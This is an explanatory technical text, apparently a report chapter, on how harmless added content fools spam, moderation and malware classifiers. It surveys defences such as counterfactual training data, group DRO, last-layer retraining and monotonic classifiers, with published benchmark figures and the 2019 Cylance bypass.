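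Even a well-balanced correction can raise the score of a harmless message. The notice about a school baking contest contains the same four words as the padded scam, so setting the weight of "homework" to 0 also raises the notice's scam probability, from 0.44 to 0.89.

Defenders can now use language models to write the training examples. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a moderation method that compares content on a platform with the page it leads to. For training, a language model writes some page summaries that are misleading but look acceptable, and others that are acceptable but look misleading. Including both should help prevent overcorrection. The language model works from a catalogue of scenarios, such as mismatched offers, confusion between brands and suspicious redirects, so the examples cover only tricks already in the catalogue.

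Speed also matters, because a new harmless addition keeps fooling the classifier until the defender responds. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe keeping advert classifiers up to date with new threats as a significant challenge. Their method gives a language model relevant examples when it judges an advert, and it can start enforcing against a new kind of violation within days. That shortens the time a trick works, but somebody still has to notice the trick first.

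### Counterfactual examples

Counterfactual examples, the minimally edited copies that UNMASK uses to test a classifier, can also serve as training data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, without making unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The words about sport stayed the same, so they now appear once with each label.

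An edit can also change only the shortcut and keep the label the same. Kaushik and colleagues describe earlier work in which a program swapped gendered words, for example changing "he" to "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late." Adding a paragraph about school to a scam is the same type of edit.

Edits that change the label have an advantage over adversarial training, because the editors need to know only what makes a post harmful and don't need a list of shortcuts. Suppose they add an opposite version of each of the 2,000 posts in the four-word example and leave "homework" in place. The word then appears in 110 of 2,000 harmful posts and 110 of 2,000 harmless ones, so its weight is 0. The same happens to every other irrelevant word that the editors leave in place, including words that nobody suspected of being shortcuts.

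Kaushik and colleagues saw this happen in their reviews. Simple models had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so the words stopped predicting the label once the training data included the edited copies. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on about 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half edited copies.

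| Model | Trained on originals: original reviews | Trained on originals: edited reviews | Trained on both: original reviews | Trained on both: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| Support vector machine | 85.1 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| LSTM | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Naive Bayes did slightly worse than guessing on edited reviews when trained only on originals, because many of the words the workers hadn't changed were still associated with the old label. Training on both original and edited reviews lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 1.4 percentage points for the support vector machine and 1.7 for BERT, which also had the least to gain, while the other two models improved.

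Some of the gain may come from models learning how these workers edit, since the same workers edited both the training and test reviews. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Reviews from other websites are a fairer test. On Amazon product reviews, training on both original and edited reviews raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 66.9% to 82.6% and that of BERT from 80.0% to 85.1%. One of the five models tested did slightly worse.

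The proportion of edited copies also matters. When Kaushik and colleagues added 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, naive Bayes still classified only 48.4% of the edited test reviews correctly. Editing enough text to match a large training set would be expensive, since each review took a worker about five minutes and cost $0.65.

Freer edits may work better than strictly minimal ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits tend to produce simplistic changes. It used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on edits made by people.

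Kaushik and colleagues' results are good evidence that counterfactual examples weaken shortcuts. However, they tested on reviews in which only the opinion had been changed, whereas someone trying to fool a classifier keeps the harmful message and adds something cheerful.

### Rewriting the harmful part

*Disarming Strategic Text*, a Microsoft study by Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the sender's method. It presents a method meant to protect moderation classifiers from people who exploit harmless co-occurrence patterns or use euphemisms and disguise. Several language models first mark the span that breaks the rule, and the method uses the spans on which they agree. A rewriting step, guided by the written policy, then replaces each span with something the policy allows. The method classifies the new text again and keeps it only if the label has changed.

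Changing only the harmful part of a prize scam that includes a paragraph about school would produce a harmless post with the same paragraph. A classifier trained on both versions can tell them apart only by the part that changed.

Meisheri and colleagues tested the method on real advert moderation and on toxic comments. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 6.3 points and made the classifiers more robust to adversarial triggers. That area measures how well a classifier ranks items overall, not how much harmless text a sender would have to add to get a post through. The best proportion of rewritten examples differed between tasks, so an operator has to find it by experiment.

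In the four-word example, suppose the defender removes "prize" and "claim" from all 1,000 harmful posts and changes nothing else. The training set then has 1,000 harmful posts and 2,000 harmless ones.

| Word | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| prize | +2.30 | +3.00 |
| claim | +1.39 | +2.08 |
| homework | −2.30 | −1.70 |
| recipe | −1.61 | −1.10 |

The score now starts at −0.69, because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by two to one. The padded scam scores 1.58, and its estimated probability of being harmful rises from 0.44 to 0.83. The classifier catches it, but "homework" and "recipe" together still lower the score by 2.80, and adding more words like them would get the scam past the classifier.

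The shortcut survives because few of the original harmful posts mentioned homework, and rewriting can only copy the harmless text that harmful posts already contain. Adding several rewrites of each post would shrink the negative weights further, but it would also make harmful posts rarer in the training data and lower the starting score. This trade-off may be one reason the best proportion varies.

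Rewriting can also turn harmless comments into hateful ones. *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents GENES, a method that does this with a fairly small language model. The model generates rewrites, and GENES scores each one on how hateful a classifier rates it and how close it stays to the original. Gradients from the classifier steer the choice of words towards hate, and GENES rejects any rewrite that strays too far from the original meaning.

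They added 800 generated comments to a training set of 1,000 hateful and 4,000 ordinary comments from Reddit. They then tested the resulting classifier on comments from the same source and on two Twitter datasets. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the hateful and ordinary classes.

| Test data | No generated comments | GENES | GPT-4o mini, prompted | GENES, guided by LatentHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
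| CADD (Reddit, same source) | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.826 | 0.823 |
| AbuseEval (Twitter) | 0.696 | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.757 |
| LatentHate (Twitter) | 0.681 | 0.578 | 0.633 | 0.654 |
| Average | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.745 |

GENES improved the classifier on AbuseEval but made it worse overall on LatentHate, and on average the classifier performed better without it. On LatentHate, GENES raised the share of hateful comments caught from 76% to 93% but lowered precision from 66% to 57%.

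Van Supranes and colleagues trace this to a difference in definitions. In LatentHate, a comment seems to count as hateful only if it attacks a social group. GENES mostly made comments ruder, for example by adding an insult to "You could just stay in your state". The classifier apparently learned to treat rudeness as a sign of hate, which is a new shortcut. The results in the last column look better, but in that test a classifier trained on LatentHate guided the rewriting. A defender rarely has that much information about the posts that will arrive next. The experiments also didn't include hateful comments with harmless text added.

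### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The defender can also keep the data and change the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss:

average loss = sum of the losses on all *n* items / *n*

Only 10 of the 2,000 posts in the four-word example are harmful and contain "homework", so they hardly affect the average loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on every other post and a loss of 3 on each of those ten, which means it gives their correct label a probability of only 5%. Its average loss is 0.11. Model B has a loss of 0.2 on every post. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it favors model A, although model A lets through nearly every scam that mentions homework.

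Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study an objective called group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. The defender first divides the training items into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected shortcut. In the example there would be four: harmful or harmless, with or without "homework". Training then minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

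group DRO loss = maximum over groups *g* of (sum of the losses in *g* / number of items in *g*)

Model A now has a loss of 3 and model B a loss of 0.2, so training prefers model B.

A large neural network can make this objective ineffective by memorising the rare items. Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on every training group, which left almost no error for the objective to reduce, but the networks still failed on new items from the rare groups. The remedy was to stop training early or penalise large weights.

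The Waterbirds test uses photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can score well by relying on the background. Group DRO with early stopping classified 86.0% of the worst group correctly, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, but its overall accuracy was 93.2% instead of 97.3%. On a task that involves judging how two sentences relate, where words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.7% to 77.7%.

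### Giving errors extra weight

Group DRO needs to know, for every training item, whether the shortcut is present. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this labelling by using a first model's mistakes as a guide. They train a model briefly, so that it learns the easy shortcuts but not the exceptions, and collect the training items it gets wrong in an error set. They then train a second model with extra weight on that set:

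loss = λ × (sum of the losses in the error set) + (sum of the losses on all other items)

If the first model passes the ten harmful posts that mention homework and λ is 50, those posts count as much as 500 ordinary ones.

The error set is only a rough guide to the worst group. In CivilComments, a large collection of online comments, it contained 97% of the comments in that group, but they made up only 8% of the set. Mislabeled items also tend to end up in the set, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

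Just Train Twice still needs some labels for the shortcut. Liu and colleagues chose λ and the length of the first training run using a validation set with the groups marked. The method then got 86.7% of the worst Waterbirds group right, compared with 62.5% when they chose the settings by overall accuracy. A small labelled set can be enough, since 119 images gave 86.9%. But somebody has to know which shortcut to label, and Liu and colleagues say that this may be difficult in real applications.

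### Retraining only the last layer

A neural classifier first turns an item into a list of learned features *z*, and its last layer then combines them, much as a word-count classifier adds up weights:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b*

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks often learn the proper features but give them too little weight in the last layer. Their ordinary Waterbirds network got 73.8% of the worst group right. It got 93.7% right on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background, without any retraining, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

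Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, keeps the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size. In that set, the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Ravuru and Srivastava used this kind of retraining after UNMASK had found the groups automatically.

Retraining the last layer fails if the network never learned the proper feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in one half. They could usually recover the harder half from the network, except when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the other half was much more complex, such as a car or a truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that a network can learn a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one. In their tests,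 retraining on features selected from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### What the benchmarks show

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the three methods. The table shows accuracy in percent on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, which groups comments by the identities they mention and whether they are toxic.

| Method | Items that need shortcut labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
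|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation items | 86.7 | 93.3 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation items | 91.4 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation items | 92.9 | 94.2 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

On the comments, all three methods raised accuracy on the worst group by about 14 points, but the retrained classifiers still misclassified about three in ten comments in that group. Deep Feature Reweighting had the highest worst-group accuracy by a fraction of a point, but it also lowered average accuracy the most, by 4.9 points. On a platform with a million posts a day, that drop would mean 49,000 more mistakes a day. Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy by only one point.

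Liu and colleagues also mention that balancing toxic and harmless comments in training worked about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. Much of the gain on that dataset may therefore come from correcting the shortage of toxic comments rather than from removing a shortcut.

More recent comparisons suggest that such results are hard to reproduce with realistic data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting and three newer methods on images. They used little training data and a very strong shortcut also present in the validation data. The newer methods, which use explanations of a model's decisions to correct it, generally did better. The most consistent method adds counterfactual images to the training data.

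Delzer and Bender also found that the validation data contained too few exceptions to the shortcut for choosing settings reliably. An automatic tool for labelling the groups worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. The same problem would probably affect a scam filter, since a sender's new trick is rare in older data.

Benchmark results can hide how much some methods depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compared many methods and picked each one's final version by its worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to compute, even when the method used none in training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) makes the dependence clearer by listing group DRO as needing group labels for training, and Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting as needing them for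 validation.

### Relationships that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation replaces labels for the shortcut with labels for where the data came from. Delzer and Bender describe an environment as a subset of the data produced by its own distinct process, such as posts from one website. The method looks for features Φ that work with the same last layer *w* in every environment:

minimise the sum over environments *e* of loss*ₑ*(*w*, Φ), where *w* must also be the best last layer for Φ in each environment taken alone

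That condition is difficult to enforce exactly, so practical versions add a penalty when an environment would prefer a different last layer.

Suppose "homework" has a log-odds weight of −2.30 on a school forum and 0 on a shopping site, while "prize" has a weight of +2.30 on both. No single weight for "homework" is best on both sites, so the method should drop it and keep "prize". The defender doesn't have to suspect "homework", but does need environments where the word's usefulness differs.

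This requirement is a serious weakness against deliberate evasion. If scammers on every site happen to avoid the word "homework", the word has the same negative weight everywhere, so the method keeps that weight. A relationship can be stable among people who aren't trying to evade the classifier and still fail when someone adds one word to a message. The defender could treat a batch of known attacks as another environment, but would then need examples of the attack, as in adversarial training.

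Delzer and Bender did not include invariant risk minimisation among the methods they tested. They note that several earlier benchmarks of such methods had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the best alternatives.

### From known groups to a sender who adapts

Group DRO offers a kind of guarantee. If the average loss is at most 0.2 in every group, it is at most 0.2 in any mixture of those groups, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The share of scams that mention homework could rise from 1% to 100% without pushing the average loss above 0.2.

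But the limit holds only if the new scams resemble those already in the group. A scam followed by three paragraphs about school doesn't resemble a harmful post that mentions homework once. A scam with a paragraph about choir practice belongs to the group "harmful, without homework", but perhaps none of the 990 training posts in that group mentions a choir. The group's average loss then gives almost no information about the classifier's loss on this post.

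A new cue is like a shortcut with no exceptions in the training data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes results for Waterbirds when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images and when it always matched. When it always matched, accuracy on the worst group was lower, falling from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training and from 79.1% to 61.5% for Learning from Failure, a method similar to Just Train Twice. Learning from Failure still helped when there were no exceptions, but it did no better than ordinary training did when 5% of the training images were exceptions.

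Worst-group accuracy also measures performance on ordinary members of a group, whereas a sender can look for unusual ones. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the harmful posts in its worst group. If each version of a scam had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a sender who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Versions of the same scam aren't independent, which could make the sender's task harder. But a sender who learns from each verdict can do much better than random guessing, as Lowd and Meek's word searches showed.

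Adding more groups soon becomes impractical. Ten suspected words, each present or absent, form 1,024 combinations. With two labels, there are 2,048 groups, more than the number of posts in the four-word example. Most groups would be empty. A defender can track each word separately, as the CivilComments benchmark does with identities, but this leaves combinations unchecked, and senders add several words at once.

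Sagawa, Liu, Kirichenko and their colleagues measured accuracy on fixed groups in fixed test sets. They were studying rare or neglected groups, not people trying to evade a classifier, so their results can't show how long a retrained classifier would keep working against a sender who looks for new words.

Deep Feature Reweighting may be the most useful of these methods in that contest because it is fast. Once the network has computed the features, training a new last layer takes minutes, even for more than a million images. An operator who notices a new kind of filler could collect some harmful posts that contain it, balance them with harmless ones and repair the classifier the same day.

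Repeated repairs can make the classifier increasingly likely to flag honest messages. The word-count classifier gave the baking-contest notice a scam probability of 0.44 at first, 0.89 after the defender neutralised "homework", and 0.976 after the defender also neutralised "recipe". The bare scam has the same probability of 0.976.

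## Can a classifier be built so that harmless additions cannot lower its score?

Retraining can remove the negative weight of "homework", but the sender can then use another harmless word. Some researchers have instead changed how a classifier combines evidence. They either score the parts of a message separately, so that a harmless part can't cancel a harmful one, or let no feature lower the score.

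### Scoring the parts of a message

In multiple-instance learning, a program judges an item by its parts and flags the whole item if any part is harmful. The method comes from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and works if any of them binds to the target protein. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) applied it to spam filtering. The filter learns from labels on whole messages, so nobody has to mark which part of a message is spam.

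The filter estimates the probability *p* that each part is spam, then combines the estimates:

probability that the message is spam = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose a filter splits the padded scam from the four-word example into "claim prize" and "homework recipe", with spam probabilities of 0.976 and 0.02. The probability that both parts are legitimate is 0.024 × 0.98, so the message's spam probability is 1 − 0.024 × 0.98 = 0.976. A classifier that scores all four words together gives it 0.44.

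This rule can give long, innocent messages high scores. If an innocent email has 20 parts and each has a spam probability of 0.05, the whole email gets 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Training on whole messages should lower the estimates for ordinary parts, but each extra part still adds a chance of a false positive.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting an email. The simplest cuts it in half. Another sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, based on how often each word appeared in spam and legitimate training emails. The other two, projection and subtraction, make two versions of the email by comparing it with the average spam message and the average legitimate one.

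They tested these filters on 36,674 emails in date order, training on one batch and testing on the next. In the main test, they added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. In a harsher test, they added every good word that the filter used as a feature to all of the spam. The table shows the share of spam caught, with each filter's precision set at 0.9 in the first two columns.

| Filter | No added words | 500 words added to half of the spam | All usable good words added to all spam |
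|---|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.743 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.416 |
| Split by projection | 0.938 | 0.607 | 0.466 |
| Split by subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 | 0.348 |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.057 |
| Support vector machine, no splitting | 0.984 | 0.531 | 0.034 |
| Naive Bayes, no splitting | 0.984 | 0.500 | 0.055 |

The middle column understates the attack's effect because half of the spam had no added words. A filter that caught only the unaltered half would score about 0.5. If logistic regression caught unaltered spam as often as before, it caught about 15% of the padded messages, whereas the filter that split by type of word caught about 89%.

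Sorting by type works well because the added words mostly end up in the legitimate-looking group, not the spam-like one. But Jorgensen and colleagues considered even this filter defeated in the harsher test, where its precision fell to 0.77. When they made it use only the spam-like words, adding good words had no effect, but it never caught more than 76% of spam. The full filter caught a similar 74% in the harsher test, so the attack may have removed most of what it gained from the other two groups.

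### Mixing harmless words into every part

A sender who knows that a filter cuts messages in half can put harmless words in both halves. Suppose the scam now reads "claim homework recipe" in one half and "prize homework recipe" in the other. The halves have spam probabilities of 0.07 and 0.17, so the whole message gets 1 − 0.93 × 0.83 = 0.23. The sender must add four words instead of two, but the scam gets through.

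Jorgensen and colleagues tested this by inserting three good words before and after every six words of the spam, up to 500 good words in all. The filter that cuts messages in half then caught 0.506 of the spam, compared with 0.673 when they put the same number of good words at the end. Since half of the spam was again unaltered, the filter probably caught very little of the altered spam. A very long block of good words has a similar effect, because it extends into both halves of the message.

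Smaller parts can mix less harmless content with harmful content, and a one-word part can't mix them at all. But a filter that scores each word alone can't use the surrounding words to tell a real prize from a fake one.

### A score that can only rise

A monotonic classifier has a score that can't fall when someone adds features. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define it by comparing two items with features *x* and *x*′:

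if *xᵢ* ≤ *xᵢ*′ for every feature *i*, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

If a classifier records which words are present, and no word's presence can lower its score, adding a new word changes only one feature from 0 to 1, so the new score is at least as high as the old one. If the original message was above the threshold, the padded one is too, however many words the sender adds and however much the sender knows about the classifier. FRAUDAR's group score resists camouflage for a similar reason, since reviews of products outside the group don't reduce it.

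A classifier that adds up weights is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. A neural network is monotonic if no layer has negative weights and its activation functions never decrease as their input increases. Decision tree software can limit the values on each branch so that the presence of a feature never lowers the score.

The table shows what happens in the four-word example when the defender sets the negative weights to zero.

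| Words in the post | Ordinary classifier | Negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| claim, prize | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| claim, prize, homework, recipe | 0.44 | 0.976 |
| prize, homework | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The classifier now catches the padded scam, but it also mistakes a pupil's message about a homework prize for a scam. Developers can reduce such false alarms by training the classifier with the constraint in place instead of deleting weights afterwards. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that such a classifier still uses harmless items during training to learn how much harmful evidence it needs before it flags anything.

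In the example, the classifier might learn to flag only text that scores at least 3. It would then pass the pupil's post, where "prize" alone scores 2.30, and flag the padded scam, where "claim" and "prize" together score 3.69. But it would also pass a scam that mentions only a prize. Training under the constraint can therefore reduce false positives but add false negatives.

### What the constraint costs

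Most tests of monotonic classifiers concern malware (harmful programs such as viruses). A malware author can add unused code or text to a program without changing what it does, much as a scammer can add a paragraph about school to a scam message.

Incer and colleagues used about 1.1 million programs, scanned between 2011 and 2014. They kept only features that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program open more files, but making it open fewer might break it. They left out the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can easily replace them. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

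Incer and colleagues trained the classifiers on scans from before a given date and tested them on later ones, repeating this for five dates. On average, the ordinary classifier caught 74.6% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotonic one caught 61.9% with a rate of 1.0%. They call this difference the cost of security. Since the monotonic classifier also had half as many features, the test doesn't show how much of the drop in detection came from the constraint.

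Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and constrained versions of four classifiers. The two malware classifiers are MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and a model that looks for short byte sequences. The other two are word-based spam filters, trained on email collections from 2006 and 2007. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add content. The table gives percentages.

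| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary | Attacks that succeeded, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Byte sequences | 95.5 | 91.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 96.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 100 | 0 |

Seven added words were enough to get every message past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 one. The constraint stopped these attacks completely but reduced accuracy much more on the 2006 emails than on malware. The constrained 2006 filter caught 82% of spam with a precision of 0.912. If the test emails contained the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, it would have blocked about 15% of legitimate mail. Few people would accept that, and raising the threshold to block less of it would let through more spam.

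Fleshman and colleagues point out that their filter still did better than the best one Jorgensen and colleagues had tested under a full-knowledge attack. That older filter caught 74% of spam with a precision of 0.772. Both teams used emails from the same 2006 collection, but the newer filter used 10,000 words as features and the older one used only 500, so the comparison doesn't show that the constraint works better than splitting.

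An operator can avoid much of the loss in detection by running both kinds of classifier. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either the ordinary or the monotonic classifier did. Each needed a stricter threshold than it would alone to keep overall false positives at about 1%. Together they caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, and an attacker can't hide those programs by adding features. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so added features could still hide those.

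### Antivirus software in use

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding harmless text from a video game to the end of malware could get it past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to judge programs. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered malware files, and all of the ten most common kinds of malware from May 2019.

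The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85%, but adds that Cylance's own tests produced 50%. It doesn't describe those tests, so the difference could come from the choice of malware, the added text or the product settings. Either rate would be serious, because the attacker only has to append text to existing malware.

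BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Within days, the company released a patch in which it blocked some kinds of tampering, trained the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop attacks that used Skylight's text, but doubted that it would stop similar ones. It thought attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, rather than from tests of the patched product. In September, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the original bypass still worked on the home edition.

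Microsoft had already added monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, following Incer and colleagues' research. In a post soon after the Cylance bypass became public, Microsoft said it had three in use. They caught less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it ran them alongside those models and combined the results. One of the monotonic classifiers blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

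That is good evidence that harmless features were causing Microsoft's other models to miss real malware. Microsoft doesn't say how many devices it protected in total or how often the monotonic models blocked harmless programs, so we can't use the figure to weigh the benefit against the false alarms. Microsoft also presents these models as the main protection against attacks like the one on Cylance, but gives no results from testing them against such an attack.

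It is hard to decide which harmless features to trust, as one of Microsoft's examples shows. A digital signature normally suggests that a program comes from a known company, but some malware authors posed as registered businesses and obtained valid signing certificates. Microsoft's monotonic models do not use these certificates. Incer and colleagues did use signatures, but only those of well-known signers who had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Such signatures would be much harder for an attacker to get.

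### When adding something lowers a feature

The guarantee depends on how the classifier measures features. Suppose it uses the proportion of words in a post that are "prize" or "claim". In a four-word post containing each word once, the proportion is 0.5. If the sender adds six other words, the proportion falls to 0.2, which can lower the score even if the classifier never lowers it for any other reason.

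In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) show how much this matters. They tested classifiers on a standard set of malware features, which includes proportions of this kind, and on 40 features they chose because attackers would find them hard to reduce. They then ran eight attacks against each classifier, using 200 malware files it had caught. The table shows each classifier's AUC without an attack and the percentage of those files it still caught under all eight attacks.

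| Classifier | AUC, standard features | Files still caught | AUC, chosen features | Files still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.916 | 82.0 | 0.899 | 100 |
| Neural network, monotonic | 0.874 | 71.5 | 0.690 | 100 |
| Boosted trees, ordinary | 0.975 | 75.0 | 0.923 | 99.0 |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 0.927 | 73.5 | 0.762 | 100 |

On the standard features, the monotonic classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary ones and no harder to fool. On the chosen features, all four classifiers resisted nearly every attack, so the choice of features explains most of the resistance. Each attack used only the classifier's outputs and was limited to 60 seconds. A longer or better-informed attack might still fool the ordinary classifiers, which don't guarantee that harmless additions cannot lower their scores.

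A similar flaw explains the 0.6% of attacks that still worked against the constrained MalConv. The network reads inputs of a fixed length and fills the end of shorter files with a padding symbol. Malware files in the training data tended to be shorter than harmless ones, so the network had learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. Added content replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest preventing the padding from affecting the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies have since found the constrained MalConv vulnerable to appended content, despite its theoretical protection.

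Text classifiers with a length limit could fail in the same way. If harmless text pushes the scam past the limit, the classifier no longer receives the harmful features, and a monotonic rule can't restore them.

### Combining the two approaches

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, combine multiple-instance learning with a monotonic classifier to reduce the loss of accuracy. Their detector, MalSets, examines Android apps. It treats every feature, such as a permission the app requests, as a separate part. A neural network turns each feature *s* into a list of numbers φ₁(*s*), φ₂(*s*) and so on, and the detector keeps the highest value in each position:

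*rⱼ* = maximum of φ*ⱼ*(*s*) over all features *s* in the app

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ + *b*, with no negative *w*

Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, and because the weights aren't negative, it can't lower the score either. The network that produces the numbers needs no constraint, so it can learn more complex patterns than a fully constrained model.

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, then tested it on apps from 2022 to 2024, updating it each month with 400 new labels. The table compares its F1 score with those of older designs when nobody was trying to evade them.

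| Design | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.305 | 0.236 |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.239 |
| Neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 |

MalSets still loses a fifth of its F1 score, but its monotonic version does slightly better than the ordinary versions of the older designs. Malware was rare and changed over time in this test, which helps explain why all the scores are low.

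In the attacks, Herzog and colleagues added as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malware app. An attacker with full knowledge of the model got 96.5% of the detected malware past the ordinary version of MalSets and none past the monotonic one. Keeping only the highest values did not protect the ordinary version, because it could still give some of them negative weights.

Monthly retraining on the altered malware helped the ordinary version recover. Its F1 score under attack was 0.367, close to the monotonic version's 0.384, when the attacker stopped adding code as soon as an app got through. It was only 0.303 when the attacker tried to keep the app out of the retraining data, by adding code until the model was so confident the app was harmless that analysts were unlikely to check it. The monotonic version still scored 0.384 against this second attacker.

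### When context changes the meaning

If a harmless item contains all the features of a harmful one, a monotonic classifier must score it at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of the malware had all its features contained in a harmless app when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% did when it used every feature. The more detailed features helped separate harmless apps from malicious ones.

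More detail doesn't help when a harmless post contains an entire harmful one. A newspaper may print a threat word for word, and a bank may reproduce a scam message to warn its customers. A monotonic classifier that flags the threat or scam message by itself must also flag the report or warning. The same applies to "No Muslim deserves to die", a HateCheck sentence that adds one word to a hateful statement and reverses its meaning. Satire can depend on context in a similar way, as when a parody site presents an extreme opinion as its own.

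Splitting a post into parts has the same drawback. A classifier that judges each paragraph separately will flag a quoted threat even if the next paragraph condemns it. Larger parts include more context, but they also let a sender put more harmless material in the same part as the harmful content.

A different design can't remove this conflict, because it follows from what the defender wants. Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. Anyone who posts a threat can add a sentence condemning it. A detector that is robust against such additions must therefore ignore the sentence, even when the writer is sincere. For example, the hostile phrase "the terrorist Daesh", which a user attached to the Islamic State video, could come from a journalist or from a supporter trying to avoid removal.

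Ignoring context probably does more harm now than it did when HateCheck appeared. The older classifiers mostly failed on negated hate and on posts quoting hate to condemn it, so a one-way rule would have made them only slightly worse. The recent language models that Wang and Song tested handled quoted hate much better, and a strict one-way rule would remove that ability.

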